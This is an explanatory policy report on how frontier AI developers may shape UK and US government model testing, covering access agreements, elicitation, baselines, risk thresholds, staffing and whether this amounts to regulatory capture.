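# How frontier AI developers influence government testing methods and risk thresholds

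## Who tests frontier AI models for governments, and what regulatory capture means

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Only a few companies build them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Since 2023 the British and American governments have run their own tests on these developers' models, often before their public release. Officials want to know, for example, whether a model can break into computer networks or help an untrained person make a biological or chemical weapon.

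The AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States lead government testing of frontier AI models. The US national laboratories, which are government research sites such as Los Alamos, add expertise in nuclear and biological weapons.

The developers take part by voluntary agreement, and they know their own models better than any official does. That gives them openings to influence what officials test, how officials score the results and at what point a result counts as alarming. Critics fear regulatory capture, an old term from political economy that people use loosely. Whether it fits this case depends partly on what powers the testing bodies have.

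### The British institute

The UK government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at a global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. According to the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, its first task was to have tests ready before the next generation of models came out, so that developers would not be marking their own homework. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, was still using the phrase in an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

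The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) explains the reasoning in more detail. Companies did most of the testing of their own advanced models, and nobody outside could verify the results. Only a government can run some tests, because they require very sensitive national security knowledge. The institute would therefore evaluate models, do safety research and pass information between companies, officials and researchers. Ministers also specified that it is not a regulator, does not declare any system safe and is not responsible for release decisions.

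Three months later the AI Safety Institute (2024) restated those limits and described itself as "a secondary check". It could not test every model, so it chose by estimated risk, using proxies such as training compute and how widely available the model would be. It kept the details of its methods secret so that nobody could game them, and it planned to publish only some of its results. It gave developers feedback without any warranty of accuracy and left them to decide how to respond. The body became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Fourth progress report*.

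The institute's legal position has changed little since. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the British arrangements for AI safety. The state has no statutory right to obtain models for testing and no power to restrict or halt their deployment. The MPs called the institute's work invaluable, but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about how safe a model is.

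Access became uncertain in September 2026, when the institute wrote in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the company's Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also cites reports from that month that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. A minister confirmed in October that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

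Parliament may yet require some cooperation from AI companies. In October the government tabled a clause on them for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and commentators have described the new powers very differently. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a hostile account, described very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their products and sanction those that refuse. Miller, in *Cyber security*, an opinion piece by a vendor of AI security who wants a stronger bill, described only a power to gather information after someone loses control of an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own). They may have had different clauses in mind. MPs debated the bill in late November. AISI itself would not gain the power to stop a release on either account.

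### The American centre

The US counterpart originated in a 2023 executive order by President Biden, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, and was also originally called an AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to SSTI's summary at the time, its new priorities made it industry's primary point of contact with the government for testing and joint research.

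It is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its third name, on NIST's official page. The change presumably follows from an executive order of late September 2026 that directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes. The new name was in use by 12 October, when it appeared in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Most of the agreements and test reports use the older acronym, so CAISI remains the more convenient name for the body in all periods.

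According to NIST, the centre's staff write guidelines, help industry develop voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security. They concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They also assess foreign adversaries' AI systems and represent the United States abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. None of the functions NIST lists allows the centre to forbid or delay a model's release, or to attach conditions to it.

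The centre also had no basis in statute as of summer 2026. A House of Representatives committee advanced a bill in June to write it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until such a bill passes, the executive branch can rename the centre and redirect its work as it likes, and it has already done both.

The centre is also small and unsettled. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. In April 2026 a new director, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, was out within four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress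 began to ask why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

### The national laboratories

Los Alamos and its sister laboratories, which belong to the Department of Energy, are far older than either institute. Their scientists have the secret knowledge needed to judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is both correct and dangerous. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, so it must get that knowledge from other agencies. NIST lists the Department of Energy among the bodies that CAISI works with to develop its methods. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the current agreements with developers support testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across government give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency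 group of experts on AI and national security.

The laboratories are research institutions and do not license AI models, so a worrying result at Los Alamos does not oblige a company to act. None of the three kinds of tester can therefore block a release on its own authority. Other parts of government have more leverage, and Executive Order 14409 now singles out models whose cyber capability passes a classified threshold.

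### Who signed first

The US agreements came in two rounds, twenty-one months apart:

- **November 2023.** The UK launches the AI Safety Institute.
- **April 2024.** The British institute tests publicly available frontier models on cyber, chemical and biological tasks, on their safeguards and on their ability to act autonomously.
- **August 2024.** The US institute announces agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, a date that comes from MeriTalk.
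- **19 November 2024.** The two institutes announce a joint pre-deployment test, one that takes place before release, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a post by the AI Security Institute.
- **14 February 2025.** The British body becomes the AI Security Institute.
- **June 2025.** The Commerce Department turns the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI.
- **5 May 2026.** CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and puts its completed evaluations at more than 40, some of them on models still unreleased.
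- **October 2026.** CAISI is by now operating as CAISSI.

These dates show when companies signed agreements with the US government, which may differ from when anyone first tested their models. Officials can test a model already on the market without permission, as the British exercise of April 2024 showed. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic had the only announced US agreements for twenty-one months, while officials were still working out how to test. If early partners influence testing methods, these two companies' influence should be the easiest to find.

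The government also has influence in this relationship. According to NIST, the government renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan.

### Five terms, and a loaf of bread

Suppose a college wants to know how much an AI model helps complete beginners to bake a decent loaf. It finds some volunteers, gives them a kitchen for an afternoon, and asks a baker to judge the loaves without knowing who had help. That is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do. (Testers also evaluate how well a model's safeguards hold.)

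Twenty beginners try to bake a good loaf of bread using only internet search, and six succeed, a baseline of 30%. Another twenty use the model, and thirteen succeed, or 65%. The uplift is the difference between the two rates, 35 percentage points.

Those beginners typed short questions and took the first answer, so the college tries to get more out of the model. It writes better prompts, lets people send the model photographs of their dough and connects it to the oven thermometer. Now seventeen out of twenty succeed. Trying to bring out a model's full ability in this way is called elicitation, and it can include extra training of the model. The college has also decided to put a supervisor beside the ovens if the uplift reaches eight loaves in twenty. That is a risk threshold, the level at which a model needs extra safeguards or official attention.

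The numbers are invented, but they show where the room for influence lies. Suppose someone objects that beginners normally own a good cookbook, and that twelve out of twenty succeed with one. The uplift then depends on two choices:

| | Baseline: internet search (6 of 20) | Baseline: cookbook (12 of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with short questions (13 of 20) | 7 | 1 |
| Model with full elicitation (17 of 20) | 11 | 5 |

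Only one of the four results reaches the threshold of eight, but lowering the threshold to five would raise that count to three without anyone falsifying a result. A strong baseline and weak elicitation make a model look safe, which would suit a developer in a hurry to release. A developer that wanted strict rules for its competitors might prefer a weak baseline and strong elicitation.

The AI Safety Institute's uplift studies compare models with existing tools such as internet search. Its tests have not always included a human baseline. In early work with the security company Trail of Bits, experts broke a cyberattack into separate tasks and scored language models on each one against expert performance. They judged that the models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks, but nobody measured novices working alone. The institute also found that models and web search often gave people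 broadly the same information. Models sometimes added useful coaching, but they were wrong often enough that they might leave a novice worse off, so uplift can be negative.

The British government worried about elicitation from the start. In the founding paper, it listed the danger that evaluators underestimate what a system can do as a research problem. Risk thresholds are a different problem, because no measurement can settle how much risk is too much. *Guardrails for growth* lists ten gaps, the first of which is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee insists that a government accountable to Parliament must ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

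### What capture means

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry obtains its own regulation and the state runs it mainly for the industry's benefit. The usual view had been that governments regulate an industry to protect the public from it. The state can do things that no company can do for itself, above all keep new competitors out. A few large firms with a lot at stake will organise to get such favours, while millions of customers who each lose a little will not.

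On Stigler's view, a company that asks for regulation deserves as much scrutiny as one that resists it. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, raised a similar concern in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that leading developers could coordinate on safety standards. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned that this could look like "moat digging". His concern is about the companies' motives and doesn't settle whether the standards would be good.

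Ernesto Dal Bó's review *Regulatory Capture* (2006) distinguishes a broad and a narrow sense of the term. In the broad sense, capture is any process by which special interests affect what the state does. In the narrow sense, it is the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. The narrow sense fits AI testing badly because AISI and CAISI do not control any companies. The broad sense easily covers AI testing, but it would also cover nearly every consultation with industry, so it is a poor basis for an accusation.

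Daniel Carpenter and David Moss offer a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), which they edited. They define capture as industry, by its own intent and action, consistently directing regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Someone who alleges capture therefore has to say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry's efforts plausibly caused the move. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the benefit of regulation without eliminating it.

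Regulatory capture does not require bribery, or even much ill will. Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes how companies can send an agency more technical material than its staff can digest. Because the agency has to consider everything it receives, it ends up working within the companies' framing of the problem. Public-interest groups lack the resources to keep up and drop out. The paper is about American rulemaking, where the law requires agencies to deal with the comments people submit. That legal mechanism does not apply to AISI and CAISI, which make no binding rules, but they are also short of staff and expertise. The problem is particularly acute for CAISI, which has $10 million a year and deals with some of the richest companies in the world.

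Regulatory capture is a reasonable concern even though the testers don't regulate anyone, because governments can write test methods and thresholds into guidance and law. By then, choices that a few people made early on are hard to undo.

### Three claims that need separating

Allegations of regulatory capture in AI testing usually combine three claims: that developers influence the tests and thresholds, that the outcomes suit those developers, and that the outcomes depart from the public interest. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak support for another.

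Influence is the easiest to show and the least damning. Officials cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer provides it, and developers' advice can improve a test because the engineers who built a system will know of weaknesses that an outsider would miss. The AI Security Institute nonetheless sets itself a demanding standard, arguing that outside evaluators earn legitimacy through the absence of conflicts of interest, "including in choosing which risks to evaluate for". Developers' influence over that choice would matter more than their help with running a test.

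A standard may suit OpenAI or Anthropic for innocent reasons, since officials developed their methods on the models available at the time, many of which these companies made. A rule can also be justified even if incumbents can obey it cheaply. If a model could help someone attack a power grid, expensive security around it might be right, even though a smaller rival would struggle to pay for it. A close fit with an incumbent is still a reason to look harder at how the standard was developed and whether rivals had any say.

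Departure from the public interest is the serious charge, and the hardest to establish, because it requires defining the public interest first. The public interest cannot simply mean the strictest possible rules. Smith, arguing against the British clause, cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. She blames regulatory friction, though the figures alone do not prove that. But defenders also use AI models to find security flaws, so a sensible account of the public interest must include the harm from late access.

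Government testing can also go wrong without industry influence. When CAISI stopped publishing its reports, the public lost information that it could reasonably expect to have. The critics in the Associated Press report fear that the centre might mute its findings in deference to technology companies, but the pressure they describe comes from the White House. OpenAI had been asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support. When the centre's staff argue abroad against regulation of American companies, they are following a written instruction from their own government. Industry may have lobbied for that instruction, but that claim would need evidence.

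Regulatory capture occurs when developers' influence causes policy to depart from the public interest. Influence that causes no such departure is consultation, and a departure that developers did not cause is bad policy. Captured policy will normally suit developers, since companies rarely lobby against their own interests, but many policies suit them without being captured. Showing capture also requires evidence that the influence caused the bad result. Fairly ordinary evidence could show this, such as drafts of a threshold from before and after a company commented on it, or a record that officials dropped a test when a developer objected.

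## What the testing institutes depend on developers for

Records of that kind are scarce, because governments and developers have published only the outlines of their testing agreements. Those outlines still show that the institutes depend on developers for the models, help in using them, and staff who understand such systems, many of whom gained their expertise at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

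The US road safety agency runs cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards, as AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* points out. It can buy the cars it tests, but unreleased AI models are not for sale, so testing institutes depend on developers for access to them.

### What a developer hands over

A developer normally has more than one version of a model. It trains the public version to refuse dangerous requests and often adds filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. A tester who asks that version about nerve agents will mostly learn how well it refuses. To find out what the model knows, the tester needs a version that doesn't refuse.

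The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after about a year of work, describes the access that the British testers want from developers. They want the version of a model that the public will get and a "helpful only" version, which the developer has trained to be useful but not to refuse. They also want to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further on particular tasks.

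The institute also asks for regular technical discussions with the company's engineers before and during a test, and for the results of the developer's internal evaluations, which it uses for calibration. Evaluators know to try harder if their score is lower than the developer's, but they have less reason to continue once they match it.

Time may matter as much as the version. The institute sorts its tests into three tiers:

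- **Light.** Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report.
- **Standard.** If the light tests show a worrying jump in ability, testers spend one to two weeks on elicitation by hand and some probing by experts.
- **Elevated.** Extensive work by experts, which can include studies of human uplift, takes several weeks.

A developer that delivers a model ten days before launch therefore rules out the elevated tier before release, without objecting to any test. The institute reduces the problem by designing, reviewing and approving its experiments before the model arrives. It has also considered doing most of the work on an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the final one. But nobody has settled how close the resemblance must be, and the developer would know far more than the testers about what had changed between the two models.

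Both the institute and the developers have secrets to keep. To protect the companies, the institute gives code names to each main developer and each pre-release exercise, and admits only people on a named list. A developer that recorded the test questions could train its next model on them, so the institute wants guarantees that companies will not log its sessions. It would also rather not reveal its full method, but the companies need to see enough of it to trust the results. CAISI faces a similar problem and, according to NIST, has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for analysing data without seeing it.

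The American terms are harder to reconstruct. The main public account is NIST's short announcement of the May 2026 agreements:

| | In the announcement | Missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards | Which developers do so, and whether testers may train the model further |
| Timing | Tests take place before and after release | How many days before release the model arrives |
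| Duration | Nothing | How long testers keep their access |
| Confidentiality | Information-sharing, and tests in classified settings | What officials may tell Congress, allies or the public |
| Publication | Nothing | Whether a developer may review, delay or veto a report |
| Results | "Voluntary product improvements" | What happens if a developer ignores a finding |

Executive Order 14409 calls for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. An earlier draft reportedly had 90 days. Thirty days might be enough for even the slowest British tier, but that is a maximum, and the article describes no guaranteed minimum for testers.

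The silence on publication matters most for capture, because a finding cannot embarrass a developer if only the developer sees it. In Britain, some findings reach the public through the companies' own release documents. OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. This shows that developers do publish unflattering results. But each company writes its own release document, and it is unclear how much say the institute has over the contents.

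Transformer reports that in May 2026 the US Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation.

### The price of a damaging report

Voluntary access gives an institute a reason to keep quiet even if no company threatens it. The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented.

An institute that publishes an embarrassing finding about a company's model risks losing access to the company's next models. If the institute cares only about the public, it will publish only when the public benefit of doing so is larger than the expected loss. The institute can estimate that loss by multiplying the probability that the company withholds its models by the number it would withhold and the public value of testing each one.

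Let p be 0.3, n be 4 and v be 10. The expected loss is 0.3 × 4 × 10 = 12, so the institute does not publish a finding worth 8.

If the institute instead had a legal right to test, the company would have to hand over its models but could still be unhelpful, for instance by keeping its engineers away from the testers. If a test without the engineers' help were worth 7 points instead of 10, a quarrel would lose the institute 3 points per model, and the expected loss would fall to 0.3 × 4 × 3 = 3.6.

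| Public benefit of publishing | Voluntary access (loss 12) | Legal right of access (loss 3.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Withhold | Withhold |
| 8 | Withhold | Publish |
| 15 | Publish | Publish |

A legal right makes a large difference in the middle of the range, but it does not remove the incentive entirely, because the institute still wants the engineers' goodwill.

The institute in this example withholds the middling finding in good faith, because it estimates that the public gains more from four future tests. Over time, though, such decisions leave most moderately bad findings out of the public record, and outsiders cannot tell that record apart from the record of a company with good models. They also cannot check the institute's estimate of p, which an anxious official could easily set too high.

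The loss could be larger if other developers also withdrew. If the institute stood to lose twelve models instead of four, the expected loss under voluntary access would be 36. The loss could also be smaller, because developers benefit from the tests. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that CAISI adds "technical, scientific and national security expertise" to the company's own testing, according to Gold in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*. A company that withdrew after a bad report would lose that expertise and look as if it had something to hide.

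American publications loosely fit the example. The *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, defends the centre's published work and cites two of its reports. Both are about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download, so CAISI did not risk losing access by publishing them. But the centre's official tasks include assessing foreign adversaries' AI, which explains the choice equally well. The British and American institutes also published their joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, even though Anthropic could have denied them access afterwards.

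The example also leaves out the threat that governments can pose to AISI's access. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers, and nobody suggested that AISI had published anything to provoke the request. A British legal right of access would be of limited use if the US government had told an American company to refuse.

### Budgets and staff

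CAISI has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer. Its regular budget is $10 million. The other third is temporary, and is half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which is meant for upgrades to federal computer systems.

By Transformer's figures, AISI has almost six times the budget, which would put it a little below $90 million, and more than three times the staff. AP's ratio is eight to one, but it leaves out the loan, so the two estimates roughly agree. AISI can also spend up to twice as much per employee, which matters because running a large model through thousands of long tasks is expensive.

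Both institutes are tiny compared with the developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. That would have used up ten years of CAISI's regular appropriation, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gold that CAISI lacks the companies' staff and computing power for rigorous testing. She thought the new agreements could help by providing more resources. She may well be right, but getting those resources from the companies it tests would make CAISI more dependent on them.

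Congress has considered a modest remedy. A bill that a House committee advanced in June would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, about a quarter of AISI's. According to Transformer, some members wanted an amount closer to the $100 million in a broader draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, but a procedural rule barred the committee from authorising more than a ceiling set by House appropriators.

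### Company money in British research

Taxpayers fund AISI's own budget, but companies support some of the research around it. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, which mainly funds outside researchers to study how to make AI systems behave as their makers intend. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the first backers, and Amazon contributed computing credits. In February 2026 the government announced about £5.6 million from OpenAI and said the whole fund was worth about £27 million.

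OpenAI's contribution is less than a tenth of what AISI spends in a year, and it goes to a grant programme separate from the testing of OpenAI's models. If the company withdrew the money, some academics would lose funding but the testing would continue, so the contribution is unlikely to buy influence over test results. It is still awkward for an institute that bases its legitimacy on being free of conflicts of interest. Grants also affect which research problems get attention, and a company can reasonably hope that the field will work on problems that interest it.

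The British government has also signed non-binding memoranda of understanding with developers. It announced one with Anthropic in February 2025, on the day the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI), one with OpenAI that July and one with Google DeepMind that December. They cover AI security alongside subjects such as public services and economic growth. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which signed them, is also AISI's parent department. Its ministers want these companies to invest in Britain, but they also need an institute willing to embarrass the companies. I know of no published case in which the first aim overrode the second, but a director of AISI would be aware of both.

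### People who move between companies and institutes

Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, formerly led work at OpenAI on aligning language models. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its behaviour. He also founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team, now the independent organisation METR, tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. Until he joined the US institute in April 2024, he was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors.

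Staff have also left the institutes for industry. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, led it when it signed the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. She left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Christina Knight, an early senior policy adviser at the institute, moved to Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to developers.

The British institute recruited from the same companies. Geoffrey Irving, who became its research director and later its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. AISI also draws on the intelligence services. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025.

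Ian Hogarth, the institute's first chair, is a technology investor who had backed dozens of AI companies, including Anthropic. When the government appointed him in 2023, it said he had agreed to measures against conflicts of interest. The measures reportedly included selling his personal stakes in companies that build large general-purpose models.

The formal rules deal mainly with money and lobbying. US law makes it a crime for federal officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, and ethics rules normally bar new recruits for a year from specific matters involving a recent employer. Former officials may never represent a company to the government on a specific matter they handled themselves, such as a contract. These rules allowed Kelly to take a job at Anthropic but probably barred her from representing it in any dispute over the agreement she had overseen. In Britain, departing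 civil servants may need approval for an outside job, and the government can impose a waiting period or conditions, though critics have long complained that it has little power to enforce them.

Rules of this kind don't cover what people have learned to regard as normal. In a chapter of the Carpenter and Moss volume on preventing capture, James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for regulators coming to see the world as the industry does because they share its background and social circles and respect its people. An evaluator trained at OpenAI may sincerely think the company's idea of a good test is the right one. Cultural capture is plausible in AI testing but hard to demonstrate. Former insiders can also be a company's best-informed critics, and Christiano has spent much of his career warning that advanced AI could go catastrophically wrong.

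Political staff also move to developers, and their moves may matter more. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, took a job at OpenAI in June 2026, according to *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026). CAISI's renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic reflect that plan. Ball's later job doesn't show that he favoured OpenAI while drafting it.

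Democrats have also come under suspicion. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, a Biden adviser, used a little-known law to hire staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. Matheny left the White House in 2022, before the US institute existed, so the story concerns the policy climate that led to the institute, not the institute's tests.

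### Four days in April

Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, gave up his Anthropic equity and moved across the country when the Commerce Department chose him to run CAISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A strict ethics adviser would have asked him to give up the equity. He started on Monday, 20 April 2026, and was out by Thursday.

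Accounts differ on why Burns was replaced. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the Commerce Department said it had decided to move in a different direction, and sources said it had selected Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, while Burns was still onboarding. *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (Slashdot, 2026) cites anonymous Washington Post sources who said that the White House had pushed Burns out and that his time at Anthropic worried officials.

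The Post's version explains more. Departments rarely change their minds about a director in his first week, and Anthropic was in open conflict with the administration. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. The objection cannot have been to the quality of Anthropic's work, since the National Security Agency was reportedly using its Mythos Preview model at the time.

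Fall resigned in July, as the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The White House may already have been helping to run the centre by then. In October a senior Commerce official told The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, to co-manage it. CNA, which relayed the report, names them as Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

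### The June halt

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented Executive Order 14409. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, officials were increasingly worried that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was to continue testing models internally and working with other agencies. The White House said publicly that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

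The security argument has some force. A detailed report on how a model finds software flaws could help an attacker, and AISI also keeps part of its work secret. But this justifies withholding dangerous details far more than stopping all reports, including general ones about models that were already public. Rivalry inside the government is another explanation. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did, and the Journal presented the order as a victory for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

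Senator Budd objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, noting that the order lets the head of the National Security Agency decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. He asked that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible", and praised its partnerships with leading developers and its reports on weaknesses in Chinese models. According to AP, the halt was still in force in November, five months after the Journal's report.

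### Developers or politicians?

Most of the evidence suggests that politicians were responsible for both events. The White House reportedly removed Burns because of his connection with a leading developer, nearly the opposite of what a simple theory of industry capture would predict. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI only the week before the halt. American developers also lost official reports that compared them favourably with DeepSeek.

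Developers still gained something, whether or not they wanted it, because a centre that publishes nothing can't publish anything damaging about them. OpenAI's support for CAISI could also be self-interested, since it may prefer a well-funded voluntary tester to a regulator with legal powers. But a motive is weak evidence, and there is no public report of a developer asking for the halt or for Burns's removal. Evidence that one of Anthropic's competitors had asked for either would change this assessment considerably.

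The people involved are also hard to sort into developers and politicians. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who led White House AI policy until they left their posts in 2026, were venture capitalists. Kratsios had been an executive at Scale AI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as now continuing Sacks and Krishnan's work, which included a push for federal law to override state AI laws. These officials could bring an industry outlook into CAISI's management even if no company contacted them.

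Transformer concludes that CAISI's tests had little influence on how the government treated Anthropic's models. The administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, while it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. The decision came out of a struggle among Sacks, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and others with access to the president. A developer who wanted to change the outcome would have done better to lobby the president's circle than CAISI.

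Some observers saw outright favouritism. Adam Thierer, a libertarian critic of AI regulation, said the administration's priorities seemed to have shifted to "taking down Anthropic", according to the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*, attributes the clashes to the company's decision not to follow the new rules of Trump's Washington. If they are right, developers in good standing with the White House have an advantage unrelated to their part in designing tests. Disfavoured developers would also have reason to be wary of giving CAISI a model without its safeguards.

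CNA reports that a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the need to bring CAISI closer to the White House. Some of the people AP describes think that proximity to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. They may be right, but it would also let the president's staff decide more directly what the centre tests and whether anyone hears about the results.

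### Could the institutes do without the industry?

Defenders of the present arrangement reply that the institutes could not test competently without depending on developers. Few people have trained or attacked a frontier model, and most of them work for a handful of companies. If the institutes refused to hire them, their staff could run a standard list of questions but could not tell whether a poor score reflected the model or the test. If the institutes refused the access that developers voluntarily offer, they would have to wait for the public release and then test the model with its safeguards on.

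Knight makes a related argument in the podcast interview *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025). Earlier technologies, such as nuclear power, came largely out of government research, so officials had their own expertise. AI development has moved to private companies in San Francisco, and independent researchers often cannot afford the computing power to study it. The government therefore has to provide funding and work with the companies.

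CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer, which gives Christiano as its main example. AISI, which has many former company staff and good access, finds vulnerabilities that developers publicly acknowledge. Independent evaluation firms, which Altman and Dario Amodei have promoted, depend on developers even more. AP notes that companies can limit these firms' access or stop using them. A government institute at least keeps its budget when it displeases a developer.

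The reply is a good defence of hiring from developers and talking to their engineers, but a much weaker defence of keeping the terms secret. The institutes could publish the notice period, the rules on who may veto a report and each evaluator's recusals without losing expertise or revealing anything useful to a weapon-maker. They could also remain competent without letting companies withdraw at will. Bank supervisors hire former bankers and know less about a bank's books than the bank does, but a bank cannot end its inspections because it disliked the last report.

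Burns's removal makes the staffing problem worse. He gave up his equity and moved house for a job that lasted four days, and other researchers who consider leaving a developer for CAISI will know that. Many will stay where they are, and the centre will have to rely even more on what the companies choose to tell it.

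## How government tests are designed, and where developers take part

Before a developer's model arrives, staff at the AI Security Institute write down the background, the method, the scoring rules and the format of the headline findings. They call this preregistration, a term from medical trials. They leave the final prompts and tool settings open because nobody can tune those without the model. So developers have the most room to influence a test early on, when officials decide which harms to look for, and during testing, when officials try to get the model to perform well.

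The US and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. Both models are long out of date, but the reports are still useful examples because the institutes explained their choices at length.

### Choosing a harm

Every test is based on what officials call a risk model, which describes an attacker, the steps the attacker must take to hurt someone, and where an AI model might help. If the attacker is a beginner, testers should ask questions as a beginner would, because an expert's questions would test for a different danger. The AI Security Institute suggests taking the questions from recorded sessions with real beginners.

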